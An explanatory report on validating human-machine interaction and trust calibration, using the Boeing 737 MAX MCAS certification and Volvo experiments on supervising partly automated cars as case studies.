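# Testing and Validating Human-Machine Interaction in Intelligent Systems

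## What has to be tested, and why ordinary validation falls short

Human-machine interaction is the exchange of information and control between a person and a machine working on the same task. A pilot shares control of an aircraft with an autopilot, a driver supervises a car that steers itself on the motorway, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program that marks suspicious areas, and a programmer gives a job to a coding agent and reviews the result. Testing the interaction means finding out whether the person and machine together do the job safely and well. Engineers have mature methods for testing machines, and licensing bodies have them for examining people, but no test of the two together has won general acceptance. The combination is safe only if the machine behaves as the person expects and the person is right about what it can do.

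The operator is whoever uses, supervises or works beside the system, such as a pilot, driver, soldier, clinician, patient or programmer. A system's operating conditions are the situations in which its makers intend people to use it. Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, and validation shows that it serves its purpose with its real users in its real setting. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), uses the common shorthand that verification is about building the system right and validation is about building the right system. For example, a car that sounds its alarm the specified number of seconds before a handover would pass verification, but it would fail validation if half its drivers needed longer to take the wheel. Certification is a further step,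 in which an authority determines that the system complies with the applicable law and standards.

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will do a given task well in a given situation, and trustworthiness is how well the system in fact does that task in that situation. Reliance is what the operator does: she accepts the system's output, delegates to it, checks it, overrides it or switches it off. Over-reliance means relying on the system where it is wrong or worse than she is; under-reliance means rejecting it or leaving it unused where it is right or better. (Older papers write misuse and disuse.)

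Trust has other definitions. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) still uses that definition. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) takes its definition from organisational psychology, where trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party whom one has little ability to monitor. Attitudes and willingness are measured with questionnaires. Defining trust as a belief about success has a practical advantage, because a tester can compare that belief with actual success.

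Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness in each situation. Trust that is right on average can still be too high in some situations and too low in others. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust rises and falls with the system's capability. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that nobody can assess calibration directly without independent evidence of how well the system performs. The study had no such evidence, so it recorded self-assessed calibration, which is people's own judgement that their trust is about right. This measure is limited because people whose trust is badly miscalibrated have trouble recognising it.

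### A relation between three success rates

Whether a machine behaves correctly depends partly on what the operator believes about it. Suppose a car meets roadworks it cannot handle and hands back the steering with a chime. The timing of the chime is adequate if the driver expected trouble and had her hands near the wheel, but it may be too late if she thought the car could manage roadworks. Her belief comes from how the car has behaved so far, what its display shows and her training.

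A system's messages alone can greatly change how much people trust it. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which people in a virtual world followed a guidance robot to a meeting room. An emergency then broke out, and the robot offered to lead them to an exit. If the robot had made navigation errors on the way to the room, people tended to find the exit without it. An apology or explanation right after the mistake did not change this, but the same message restored trust completely when it came just before people chose whether to follow. Because only the timing of the message differed, a test of the robot's navigation would not have distinguished the two versions.

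Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried to detect bad calibration from the outside, by monitoring when people rely on the machine, and to prompt them to think again. Their 116 participants inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become more or less reliable with the weather. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* puts the two errors at issue in words: in over-trust a person wrongly believes that the machine will do the task better, in under-trust that it will do it worse. Three success rates make this exact. Let P_auto be the system's probability of success at the task, P_trust the operator's estimate of P_auto, and P_man her own probability of success without the system. Then:

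- over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

In the first case she hands the system a task she would have done better herself, and in the second she keeps one the system would have done better.

Suppose a drone of this kind succeeds in 90% of clear scenes and 60% of dusty ones, and half the scenes are clear and half dusty. The operator believes it succeeds 75% of the time in both, and she succeeds 70% of the time on her own.

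| Scene | P_auto | P_trust | P_man | Her choice and its success | Best choice and its success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 75% | 70% | relies, 90% | rely, 90% |
| Dusty | 60% | 75% | 70% | relies, 60% | inspect by eye, 70% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

On average her calibration is perfect. In a questionnaire at the end of the session, she would rate the drone at 75%, which matches its actual performance. The team would also compare well with the unaided operator, at 75% against 70%. The five points she loses show up only when evaluators look at the dusty scenes separately, where her numbers are in the order that defines over-trust.

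In the clear scenes her belief is also off by fifteen points, but this does no harm, because 75% and 90% are both above her own 70% and she would rely on the drone either way. An error in her estimate matters only if it puts the drone on the wrong side of her own success rate. A more skilled operator, who succeeds 80% of the time alone, would under-trust the same drone if she held the same belief. She would never rely on it and would score 80%, when using it only in clear scenes would give her 85%. An evaluation of the drone's display that leaves out P_man will therefore be right for only some operators. The mix of scenes also matters. If nine scenes in ten are dusty, the first operator, who always relies on the drone, scores 63%, seven points less than she would without it.

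Real operators may well think as she does. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports this habit, and its introduction cites an image-classification task by Tejeda and colleagues in which people did better than the machine on some images and worse on others. That uneven pattern makes a single average misleading.

### Why repetition does not settle it

In ordinary validation, a tester fixes the conditions, applies a known input, compares the output with the expected one, and repeats this often enough to be confident in the result. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) describes two kinds of system as incompatible with traditional verification, validation and certification, because those methods presuppose a predictable output for a given input. An adaptive system learns from experience, so its response to the same inputs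 changes over time. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs because of its internal complexity or random outside influences.

The AIAA white paper qualifies this. A neural network that controls a vehicle may try random actions during training, but the finished version is likely to respond the same way to the same state. AIAA's concern is that a slightly different state can produce a drastically different response, which hardware failure probabilities do not capture. The two diagnoses have much the same effect on the operator. She never meets exactly the same situation twice and forms her belief from cases that looked alike, so when the system treats similar-looking cases differently, her experience is a poor guide to the next one. If the system also adapts to its user, P_auto is a property of the operator and system together, and a result from one operator may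 not apply to another.

Rare failures are also hard to test. If a system fails once in 10,000 tasks, 300 operators who each do 100 tasks will see about three failures in total. Testers therefore stage failures, but an operator who sees five in an afternoon will no longer believe that the system fails only once in 10,000 tasks. Her vigilance that afternoon is weak evidence of how vigilant she would be after a year without failures. The National Research Council notes that operators grow dependent on automation that works, that conventional flight automation sometimes fails gradually and without obvious signs, and that pilots who do not practise lose proficiency. A long period of reliable service can thus raise P_trust while lowering P_man. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which the most highly automated systems, those that carry out the action themselves,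 were associated with the steepest drop in performance when the system failed.

The worst moment is often the first failure, because the operator does not expect it, and here the arithmetic turns against the tester. Call the probability of a harmful response to a first failure p: the driver grabs the wheel and swerves, say, or does nothing. The chance of seeing no harmful response in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a tester needs enough clean trials that a true rate of 1% would have produced such a run at most one time in twenty:

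0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That requires 299 trials, about 300, without a single harmful response. A machine can go through 300 trials overnight, but a person can be surprised by a first failure only once, because she expects it on the second trial. So 300 trials require about 300 people, each of whom must first use the working system long enough to form the belief she would have about it in service. If one of them responds harmfully, the same claim requires 473 people. Making separate claims for clear and dusty scenes doubles the sample, and a limit of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 people. Okamura and Yamada's 116 participants were a respectable sample for an experiment on trust. But even if each of them had met a single surprise failure and none had responded harmfully, the result would have bounded the rate of harmful responses at about 2.5%.

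There are ways to reduce this problem, but each has a drawback. A tester can leave months between failures, or vary their kind, to get more than one near-surprise from each participant, but the trials then no longer count as independent. She can also measure something continuous, such as how many seconds the driver takes to get hold of the wheel, and extrapolate from a smaller sample to the slowest one in a hundred. That works if she knows the shape of the distribution's tail, but a small sample has the least data there. Simulation can also replace some trials, but *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), which reviews models of operators for use in aviation, still describes prototypes and expensive testing campaigns as necessary at some point.

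Software updates can undo what such a campaign has established, because an update changes P_auto overnight but leaves P_trust where it was. Suppose the drone's operator has learned its habits correctly, relies on it in clear scenes, inspects dusty ones herself and scores 80%. An update then raises the drone's success in dust from 60% to 85% and lowers it in clear weather from 90% to 65%. Its average is still 75%, so a regression test on that average passes. The operator keeps working as before and now scores 65% in clear scenes and 70% in dusty ones. Her average of 67.5% is lower than either she or the drone would achieve alone. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) leaves open when an update calls for recertifying the system, the operators or both, and when operators need retraining. If every update calls for recertifying both, the test with 300 people has to be repeated each time.

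### The gap as aviation and the military described it

The National Research Council's committee listed fourteen barriers to increasingly autonomous systems in civil aviation and identified four as particularly challenging: the certification process, decision making by adaptive and nondeterministic systems, trust in those systems, and verification and validation. Human-machine integration was on the list but not among the four. The committee did discuss human operators under verification and validation, however. It explained that in the twentieth century the crew supplied nearly all the intelligence in an aircraft, and authorities could examine the aircraft and crew separately because the standards for the two were mostly independent. This no longer works once the intelligence lies partly in the software. The committee added that even with a good method for assessing intelligent software,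 the total system, including its operators, would need another approach. It guessed that the system and operators would have to respond quickly and correctly to a great number of questions and situations, which would take many trials to test, especially if the situations must come as a surprise.

The committee held that verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient" for trust, which it described as a perceived characteristic that grows from evidence and experience. It suggested granting a system authority in steps, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had done with twin-engine airliners, allowing them to fly farther from a diversion airport as engines proved reliable. The analogy is useful because service yields far more hours of experience than any trial, but it is limited because an engine's failure rate does not depend on what the pilot believes about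 the engine. Granting authority in steps also means that passengers are aboard when the first unexpected problems appear.

Lyons and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, quoted the committee's verdict on trust and tried to turn it into a procedure. They gave three reasons why autonomy is hard to validate. An autonomous system takes initiative and so behaves unpredictably; it is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest; and designers, testers, certifiers and users each want different evidence. They also described a gap in the usual safety argument. Testers check safety-critical software one component at a time and leave the interactions to later integrated tests, while the case for an aircraft's airworthiness relies on a human pilot to handle the remaining risks in untested situations. The argument therefore depends on a pilot response that nobody has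 tested. Seven years later, *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) found the same habit across defence. Many capabilities depend on the assumption that a human will step in to fix the machine's errors, and the community generally does not test that assumption effectively. The possibility that a human will overrule a correct machine is often not considered, and testing with people tends to come late in development, when changes are hard to make.

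Lyons and colleagues propose a procedure for verifying and validating a system's trustworthiness. For verification, the system must be transparent about its purpose and manner of interaction, its progress on the task, the logic behind its decisions, its awareness of the surroundings and the division of labour with its human partner. For each of these, they set out what a designer, a tester and a user should be able to confirm. A user, for instance, should be able to anticipate the system's next action. For validation, operators train with the system in scenarios that grow harder as they improve, with good and degraded communications, on tasks the system does well and tasks it does badly. The trainers may show a running tally of the system's true reliability. By the end, trainees should be able to tell under which conditions the system deserves trust.

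This addresses the right quantity, P_trust, one situation at a time, and the tally supplies the independent evidence that any judgement of calibration needs. However, it is incomplete as a test. Lyons and colleagues do not specify how many scenarios to run or what score counts as failure. Operators who have completed the course are also better informed than most people who will use the system and have already seen it fail, so their performance cannot show what an unprepared person does the first time.

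AIAA's Intelligent Systems Technical Committee, whose remit includes the verification and validation of intelligent aerospace systems, wrote a 111-page roadmap in June 2016 and a short summary for publication in late 2017. AIAA's white paper of June 2025 still lists large gaps. AIAA judges that current validation and testing requirements often take considerable effort, yet may not show that a complex autonomous system is safe. Assurance is even harder for teams of people and machines because the two sense, reason and decide so differently. More research is needed on what information keeps both aware of the shared situation, since too much or too little can erode trust. The paper defines "operational trust building" as assurance that the system operates in line with the expectations of everyone and everything involved. This is close to calibrated trust, and the paper places it under collaboration,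 separate from the definitions of verification, validation and certification.

Researchers outside that society report a similar situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that methods of human-systems integration, the discipline of designing a system around the people who will work with it, had seen only limited use for teams of humans and AI. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) criticize their own field for its many scattered methods and its lack of agreed requirements for effective research.

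### What would make a method accepted

Many methods exist for testing human-machine interaction, but none has the standing that DO-178B has for airborne software. An accepted method is a published procedure with known validity and a pass mark, recognized by a body that approves systems. DO-178B is an example for a single component. When the committee wrote in 2014, the FAA required developers of airborne software to follow its guidance, which sets out extensive examination and testing of every logic path and leads to certification. The committee thought this approach could not scale to the most complex software, which suggests that a method can remain accepted after it has stopped being adequate.

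The validity of a human-machine interaction test has two parts. The first is construct validity, which is evidence that a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A trust questionnaire that really measures how much people like the system's voice lacks construct validity, even if its scores are consistent. Behavioural measures, such as counts of how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, avoid this problem but need a known right answer for every case. The second part is the test's error rate, meaning how often it passes a dangerous system and how often it fails a safe one. The 300-person trial has good construct validity but would fail too many safe systems. If the true rate of harmful responses is 0.5%, half of what the rule permits, there is still a 78% chance that at least one of 299 people will respond harmfully and the system will fail. A workable version would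 need a larger sample and would tolerate a few harmful responses.

Testers also have to decide what counts as passing. The standard could be a ceiling on harmful responses, or a requirement that the team beat both the person alone and the machine alone in every important situation. The drone and its operator fail the second standard in the dust, where she would do better by herself. A pass mark can't be set without a common measure, and the Pentagon has held test workshops to look for one.

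AIAA doubts that more uniform rigour is the answer. It recommends that developers judge each test by how much assurance it provides for its cost, manage some risks by limiting where and how people may use the system, and use simple monitors to keep a complex controller within safe bounds. This may well be a cheaper way to make the machine safe. But it does little to address what operators believe about the system, because a limit on use protects only if users know it and keep to it.

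Getting a new certification method officially recognized is the slowest part. In the United States, it requires changes to FAA regulations, to the Advisory Circulars that explain them to industry, and to the Orders that guide the agency's inspectors. The National Research Council's committee called this process lengthy and resource-intensive, especially when the agency's staff lack the expertise. It also noted that aviation had made such changes before, for fly-by-wire controls and composite materials.

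## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification on an assumed pilot response

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX 8, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS followed a few fixed rules and did not learn, so it was far simpler than the adaptive systems that concerned the National Research Council. But Boeing's case that MCAS was safe depended on a prediction of how pilots would respond, and the test of that prediction left out many of the conditions they would face.

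### What MCAS did

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), traced MCAS to the aircraft's new engines. They were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in redesigned housings, which tended to raise the nose at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS. It counters the tendency by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that pilots adjust, or trim, so that they need not keep pushing or pulling on the control column. As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked like this:

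1. It became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack, as either one of two sensors measured it, exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.
2. It moved the stabilizer to bring the nose down.
3. Once the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. If they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

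The third step ends the sequence if the sensor is working. When the sensor is stuck at a false high value, the measured angle never falls, and each correction by the pilots delays the next cycle by only five seconds. To end the cycle, the pilots had to disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches on the control stand and then trim the aircraft by hand.

### How a prediction about pilots set the safety requirements

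Before an aircraft is certified, its manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, which lists possible failures and classifies each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the design must guard against it. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or redundancy or add to the crew's workload. The NTSB found that this classification assumed the pilots would respond in time.

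A failure's hazard class determines how strict the safety requirements are. Under the FAA's current guidance on these assessments, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a major failure condition must be "remote", while a catastrophic one must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor is a single failure. If Boeing had expected some crews to lose control after such a reading, a system that a single sensor could trigger would have been very hard to defend under that wording.

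Suppose a sensor fails in this way once in a million flights. If one crew in a hundred does not recover, the failure destroys one aircraft in 100 million flights. If half the crews do not recover, it destroys one in two million, which is fifty times as many with the same sensor. Yet the assessment does not have to state the fraction of crews that do not recover, because the FAA describes the classification of failures as necessarily qualitative.

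Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these four assumptions, among others:

- Pilots readily recognize an unwanted input and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming again or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
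- Trained crews carry out the procedures they have memorized for the failure.

The NTSB found the assumptions consistent with two certification rules and with the FAA's flight-test guide, which assumes that "the pilot will take immediate action to reduce or eliminate such forces".

Elsewhere, the FAA's guidance gives figures that correspond to "immediate." They come from test flights in which the pilot deliberately waits before correcting a staged malfunction, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). The pilot waits at least one second to represent recognition, then one to three seconds to represent reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification in 2019, observed that manufacturers seemed to use these delays as a design assumption that pilots will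 respond correctly within four seconds. Indonesian investigators gave Boeing's figure as three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

The panel objected that a test pilot knows exactly which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. It found no studies that supported the times in the FAA's guidance. In several FAA studies, private and other general-aviation pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that active airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. Yet a manufacturer had to give specific reasons for its assumed recognition time only if that time was shorter than one second.

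### The simulator test

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in an engineering flight simulator. The testers moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for the same duration as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. After Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and the hazard classification did not change.

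Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate any particular cause of an unwanted MCAS activation because it wanted to see how pilots responded whatever the cause. But the cause affects what else happens in the cockpit. When an angle-of-attack sensor reads falsely high, the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, rattles the control column. Alerts also appear because the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit (IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE). The simulator pilots faced none of these warnings and had one problem with one obvious symptom, while the airline crews had to work out which of several problems to treat first.

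The Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had never considered repeated MCAS activations during a single flight in its simulator tests. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognize a continuous unwanted nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, a failure with an established procedure. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it and resumed five seconds later, which looks different from a continuous movement.

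The test lacked construct validity (see the previous section). It measured how pilots respond to an isolated trim movement, but Boeing used the result as evidence of how they would respond to a sensor failure.

### What three crews did

A different crew had already faced the same kind of failure on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, so three crews' responses can be compared. The NTSB compiled these responses from flight-recorder data and the preliminary accident reports. The stick shaker and both disagreement alerts activated on all three flights.

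| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | Response to the automatic trim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | about 20° higher | Countered several inputs, then used the cutout switches | Landed, trimming by hand |
| Lion Air 610 | about 20° higher | Countered more than 20 inputs with electric trim | Crashed after the last few inputs were only partly countered |
| Ethiopian 302 | about 59° higher | Countered two inputs, the first only partly, then apparently used the cutout switches | Crashed after electric trim came back on |

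On the flight that landed, the captain set the switches to cutout, returned them to normal, saw the problem reappear almost at once and set them to cutout again. His crew went through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and runaway stabilizer.

The crew of Lion Air 610 asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed because their instruments disagreed. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. When they retracted the flaps, the nose-down inputs resumed and continued for six minutes. As Boeing had assumed, the pilots trimmed against the movement. They did so more than 20 times, and would have passed a test that checked only whether a pilot counters a single input. But they did not treat the movement as a runaway stabilizer.

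On Ethiopian 302, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain first trimmed against it about twelve seconds after the movement began, three times the four seconds that manufacturers seemed to assume. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the recorder data, used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

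The NTSB concluded that the three crews' responses differed from one another and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. These differences contradict the assumption that crews would respond in one predictable way. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially as two of them are known because they crashed.

### Boeing's and the FAA's side

Boeing used the same assumptions about pilot response across all its models, and the FAA accepted them. Boeing maintained that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone or with trim, and the Lion Air crew on the flight before the crash landed safely using an existing procedure. In March 2022 comments quoted by Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB wrote that "appropriate crew management" under the existing procedures would have let the Ethiopian crew recover.

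The dispute is partly about how much the second crew could have known. Few pilots had heard of MCAS before the Lion Air crash. Nine days after that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told crews to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not order formal training. The final Ethiopian report, published in December 2022, gave MCAS alone as the probable cause, as the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 noted. The NTSB called the report's finding on missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators four months before the crash. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopians about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before it activated.

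These objections mainly concern whether the crew could have recovered. To support its hazard classification, Boeing needed evidence of how often ordinary crews would recover when they first met the failure, with several alarms going off. The NTSB's 2022 comments are therefore compatible with its 2019 criticism of the certification. The Ethiopian flight also suggests that written instructions alone are a weak safeguard, since the crew apparently used the right switches but then lost their benefit.

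In January 2020, a special committee appointed to review the FAA's certification process found that the process was effective but that some of its assumptions were outdated, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. In its response, the FAA (2022) wrote that the committee had advised that safety assessments should take better account of human-machine interaction and that the agency should review the principles behind its assessments of human performance and error.

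### The 2019 recommendations and the 2020 act

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the FAA should have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and have manufacturers of other airliners do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators of the problem. It recommended that the FAA develop "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about pilots, and then write them into its regulations and guidance. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to set design standards for systems that show pilots which of several alerts to act on first, and to require airliners to have such systems.

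A joint FAA-industry study had already concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought research had probably produced better methods since then, but found no requirement to use them.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 115 requires the FAA to write regulations under which a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an airliner must assess its safety using realistic pilot response times. Section 119 makes certification conditional on the manufacturer showing that its assumptions about response times rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and that they take account of scientific consensus. But this condition takes effect only the day after the FAA issues whatever regulations its head decides are necessary following an expert review.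 Section 128 requires evaluations with airline pilots of varying experience, and the FAA changed its procedure for setting training requirements accordingly in late 2021.

The FAA approved a modified MAX for service in November 2020. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported after an investigation that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during recertification. If they were right, a test needs protection from the manufacturer's influence even when it measures the correct quantity.

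The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024, updates the criteria for these assessments. It mainly covers hidden equipment failures and consistent treatment of different systems. The four NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed all predate the MAX crashes, although one, from 2014, concerns justifying the assumptions in safety assessments.

The circular published with the rule addresses the problem more directly. It lets manufacturers count a crew's response as reducing the severity of a failure, but not as a substitute for sound design. Manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew acts, acts late or does not act at all. For MCAS with a faulty sensor, considering a late or absent response would have exposed the danger, regardless of how the simulator pilots performed. The passage does not specify how many pilots to test, how to surprise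 them or what result is good enough.

### Methods since then

The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in November 2024, reports closer scrutiny of manufacturers' assumptions about pilot response times. On Section 119, it cites new guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path but no regulation on response times.

Some of the missing procedures have come from manufacturers. In 2023, GAMA's working group found that existing guidance already covered many of the recommendations made after the crashes, but that none of it explained how to validate the human side of a hazard assessment. The group called for methods to document and validate assumptions about crews, demonstrate realistic response times and choose representative pilots. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which the group submitted to aviation authorities in the United States, Europe, Canada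 and Brazil, sets out how to identify possible errors, judge their severity and validate the analysis. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (December 2025) covers the choice of pilots, but neither document is mainly about measuring response times.

Research has not yet closed that gap either. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), written for the FAA, studied 20 incident reports and five accidents, including both MAX crashes. It found that experienced crews made well-timed decisions and that time pressure and workload affected responses. But it treated each response as a sequence of decisions and did not quantify it, so it gives designers no response time to use. An FAA advisory subcommittee urged that research on advanced alerting systems begin as soon as possible and expected it might take several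 years (FAA, 2024). *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) still called for new standards and proposed using generative AI to test procedures.

More autonomous aircraft will make the problem harder. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, a review for NASA by Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), called for research on how well the human-machine team performs as a whole and how well people cope with dangers nobody foresaw. Boeing's assessment had taken people's ability to cope with such dangers for granted with a much simpler machine.

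Aircraft manufacturers are therefore more strongly expected to justify what they assume about pilots, and there are published procedures for parts of this work, but no accepted method. GAMA's procedures come from the industry that would use them, and submitting a method to a regulator does not make it an approved means of compliance. There is still no agreed pass mark for a crew's response to a surprise failure. Testing against one could be expensive, because the 300-person trial in the previous section would become a trial of 300 two-pilot crews, or about 600 airline pilots. A design that stays safe when the crew does nothing for half a minute needs much less evidence about pilots. Boeing's later MCAS software update moved in that direction by adding layers of protection.

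## Partly automated cars: driver experiments and rating protocols

Many new cars can steer and control their speed at the same time, but the driver remains responsible for everything the car does. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane. SAE International, the engineering society whose scale of driving automation the industry uses, calls this combination Level 2. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are examples. The driver has to watch the road and intervene when the system reaches its limits. The system often gives no warning, because it cannot warn the driver about an object it has not detected.

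Boeing's case for MCAS depended on how pilots would respond to a rare failure, but a Level 2 car depends on its driver the whole time, and she may never have been taught to use it. When the system performs well, her job gets harder, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. A system that drifts towards the kerb every ten minutes keeps its driver busy and shows her where it is weak, while one that makes a mistake once a year does neither. Each uneventful hour may raise P_trust, her estimate of the system's chance of success, even for situations where it is almost certain to fail.

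### Half an hour behind a lead car

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied how people supervise a system that almost never fails. The researchers and all 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, but none of the participants developed automated driving or worked as test drivers. Each participant spent about 30 minutes in a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track, following a robot-controlled XC90 at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. The test car steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Two members of the research team rode along, one as a backup safety driver.

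At the end of the half hour, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could first see the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it, but then the lead car blocked their view. After the lead car moved aside, they had about three seconds to steer or brake.

In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road, or closed their eyes, for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest stretch lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the dummy car appeared. The test car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed, but only six drivers steered away.

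In the other two experiments, the car did not respond to the object. The 16 drivers in Experiment 2 had read a two-page manual on the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it, and they received a warning when they looked away for too long. The 60 drivers in Experiment 3 also had half an hour of training, mostly in a classroom and up to two weeks beforehand. The trainers explained that the system did not detect objects on the road and showed videos of situations in which the driver had to brake or steer. Half of this group also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

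| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders | Object | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%). The reminders worked as intended in Experiment 2, where no driver looked away for more than eight seconds, but nearly a third of these more attentive drivers still hit the bag. In Experiment 3 the bag and the dummy car each caused eight crashes among 30 drivers, so the result does not depend on drivers deciding that a bag is safe to drive over.

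The evidence on hand reminders is weaker. Nine of the 30 drivers who received them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. With samples this small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points in favour of the reminders to 29 points against. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) timed the same drivers' reactions from video and found that those who had to hold the wheel did not start steering any earlier than the others. This is a better reason than the crash counts to doubt the reminders' value.

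### Attention without the right expectation

Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, a third still never touched the wheel in response, nearly half never began to steer, and none braked. When asked afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act. One driver in Experiment 2 had been about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag".

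Several drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car because it kept its lane and its distance so smoothly. This was good evidence that the car could keep its lane, but it gave no evidence of how the car would respond to a rubbish bag in the road. Their trust lacked specificity, in the terms of the first section. P_auto was zero for the object in the lane, and even some drivers who had been through the training did not keep this in mind after half an hour of faultless driving.

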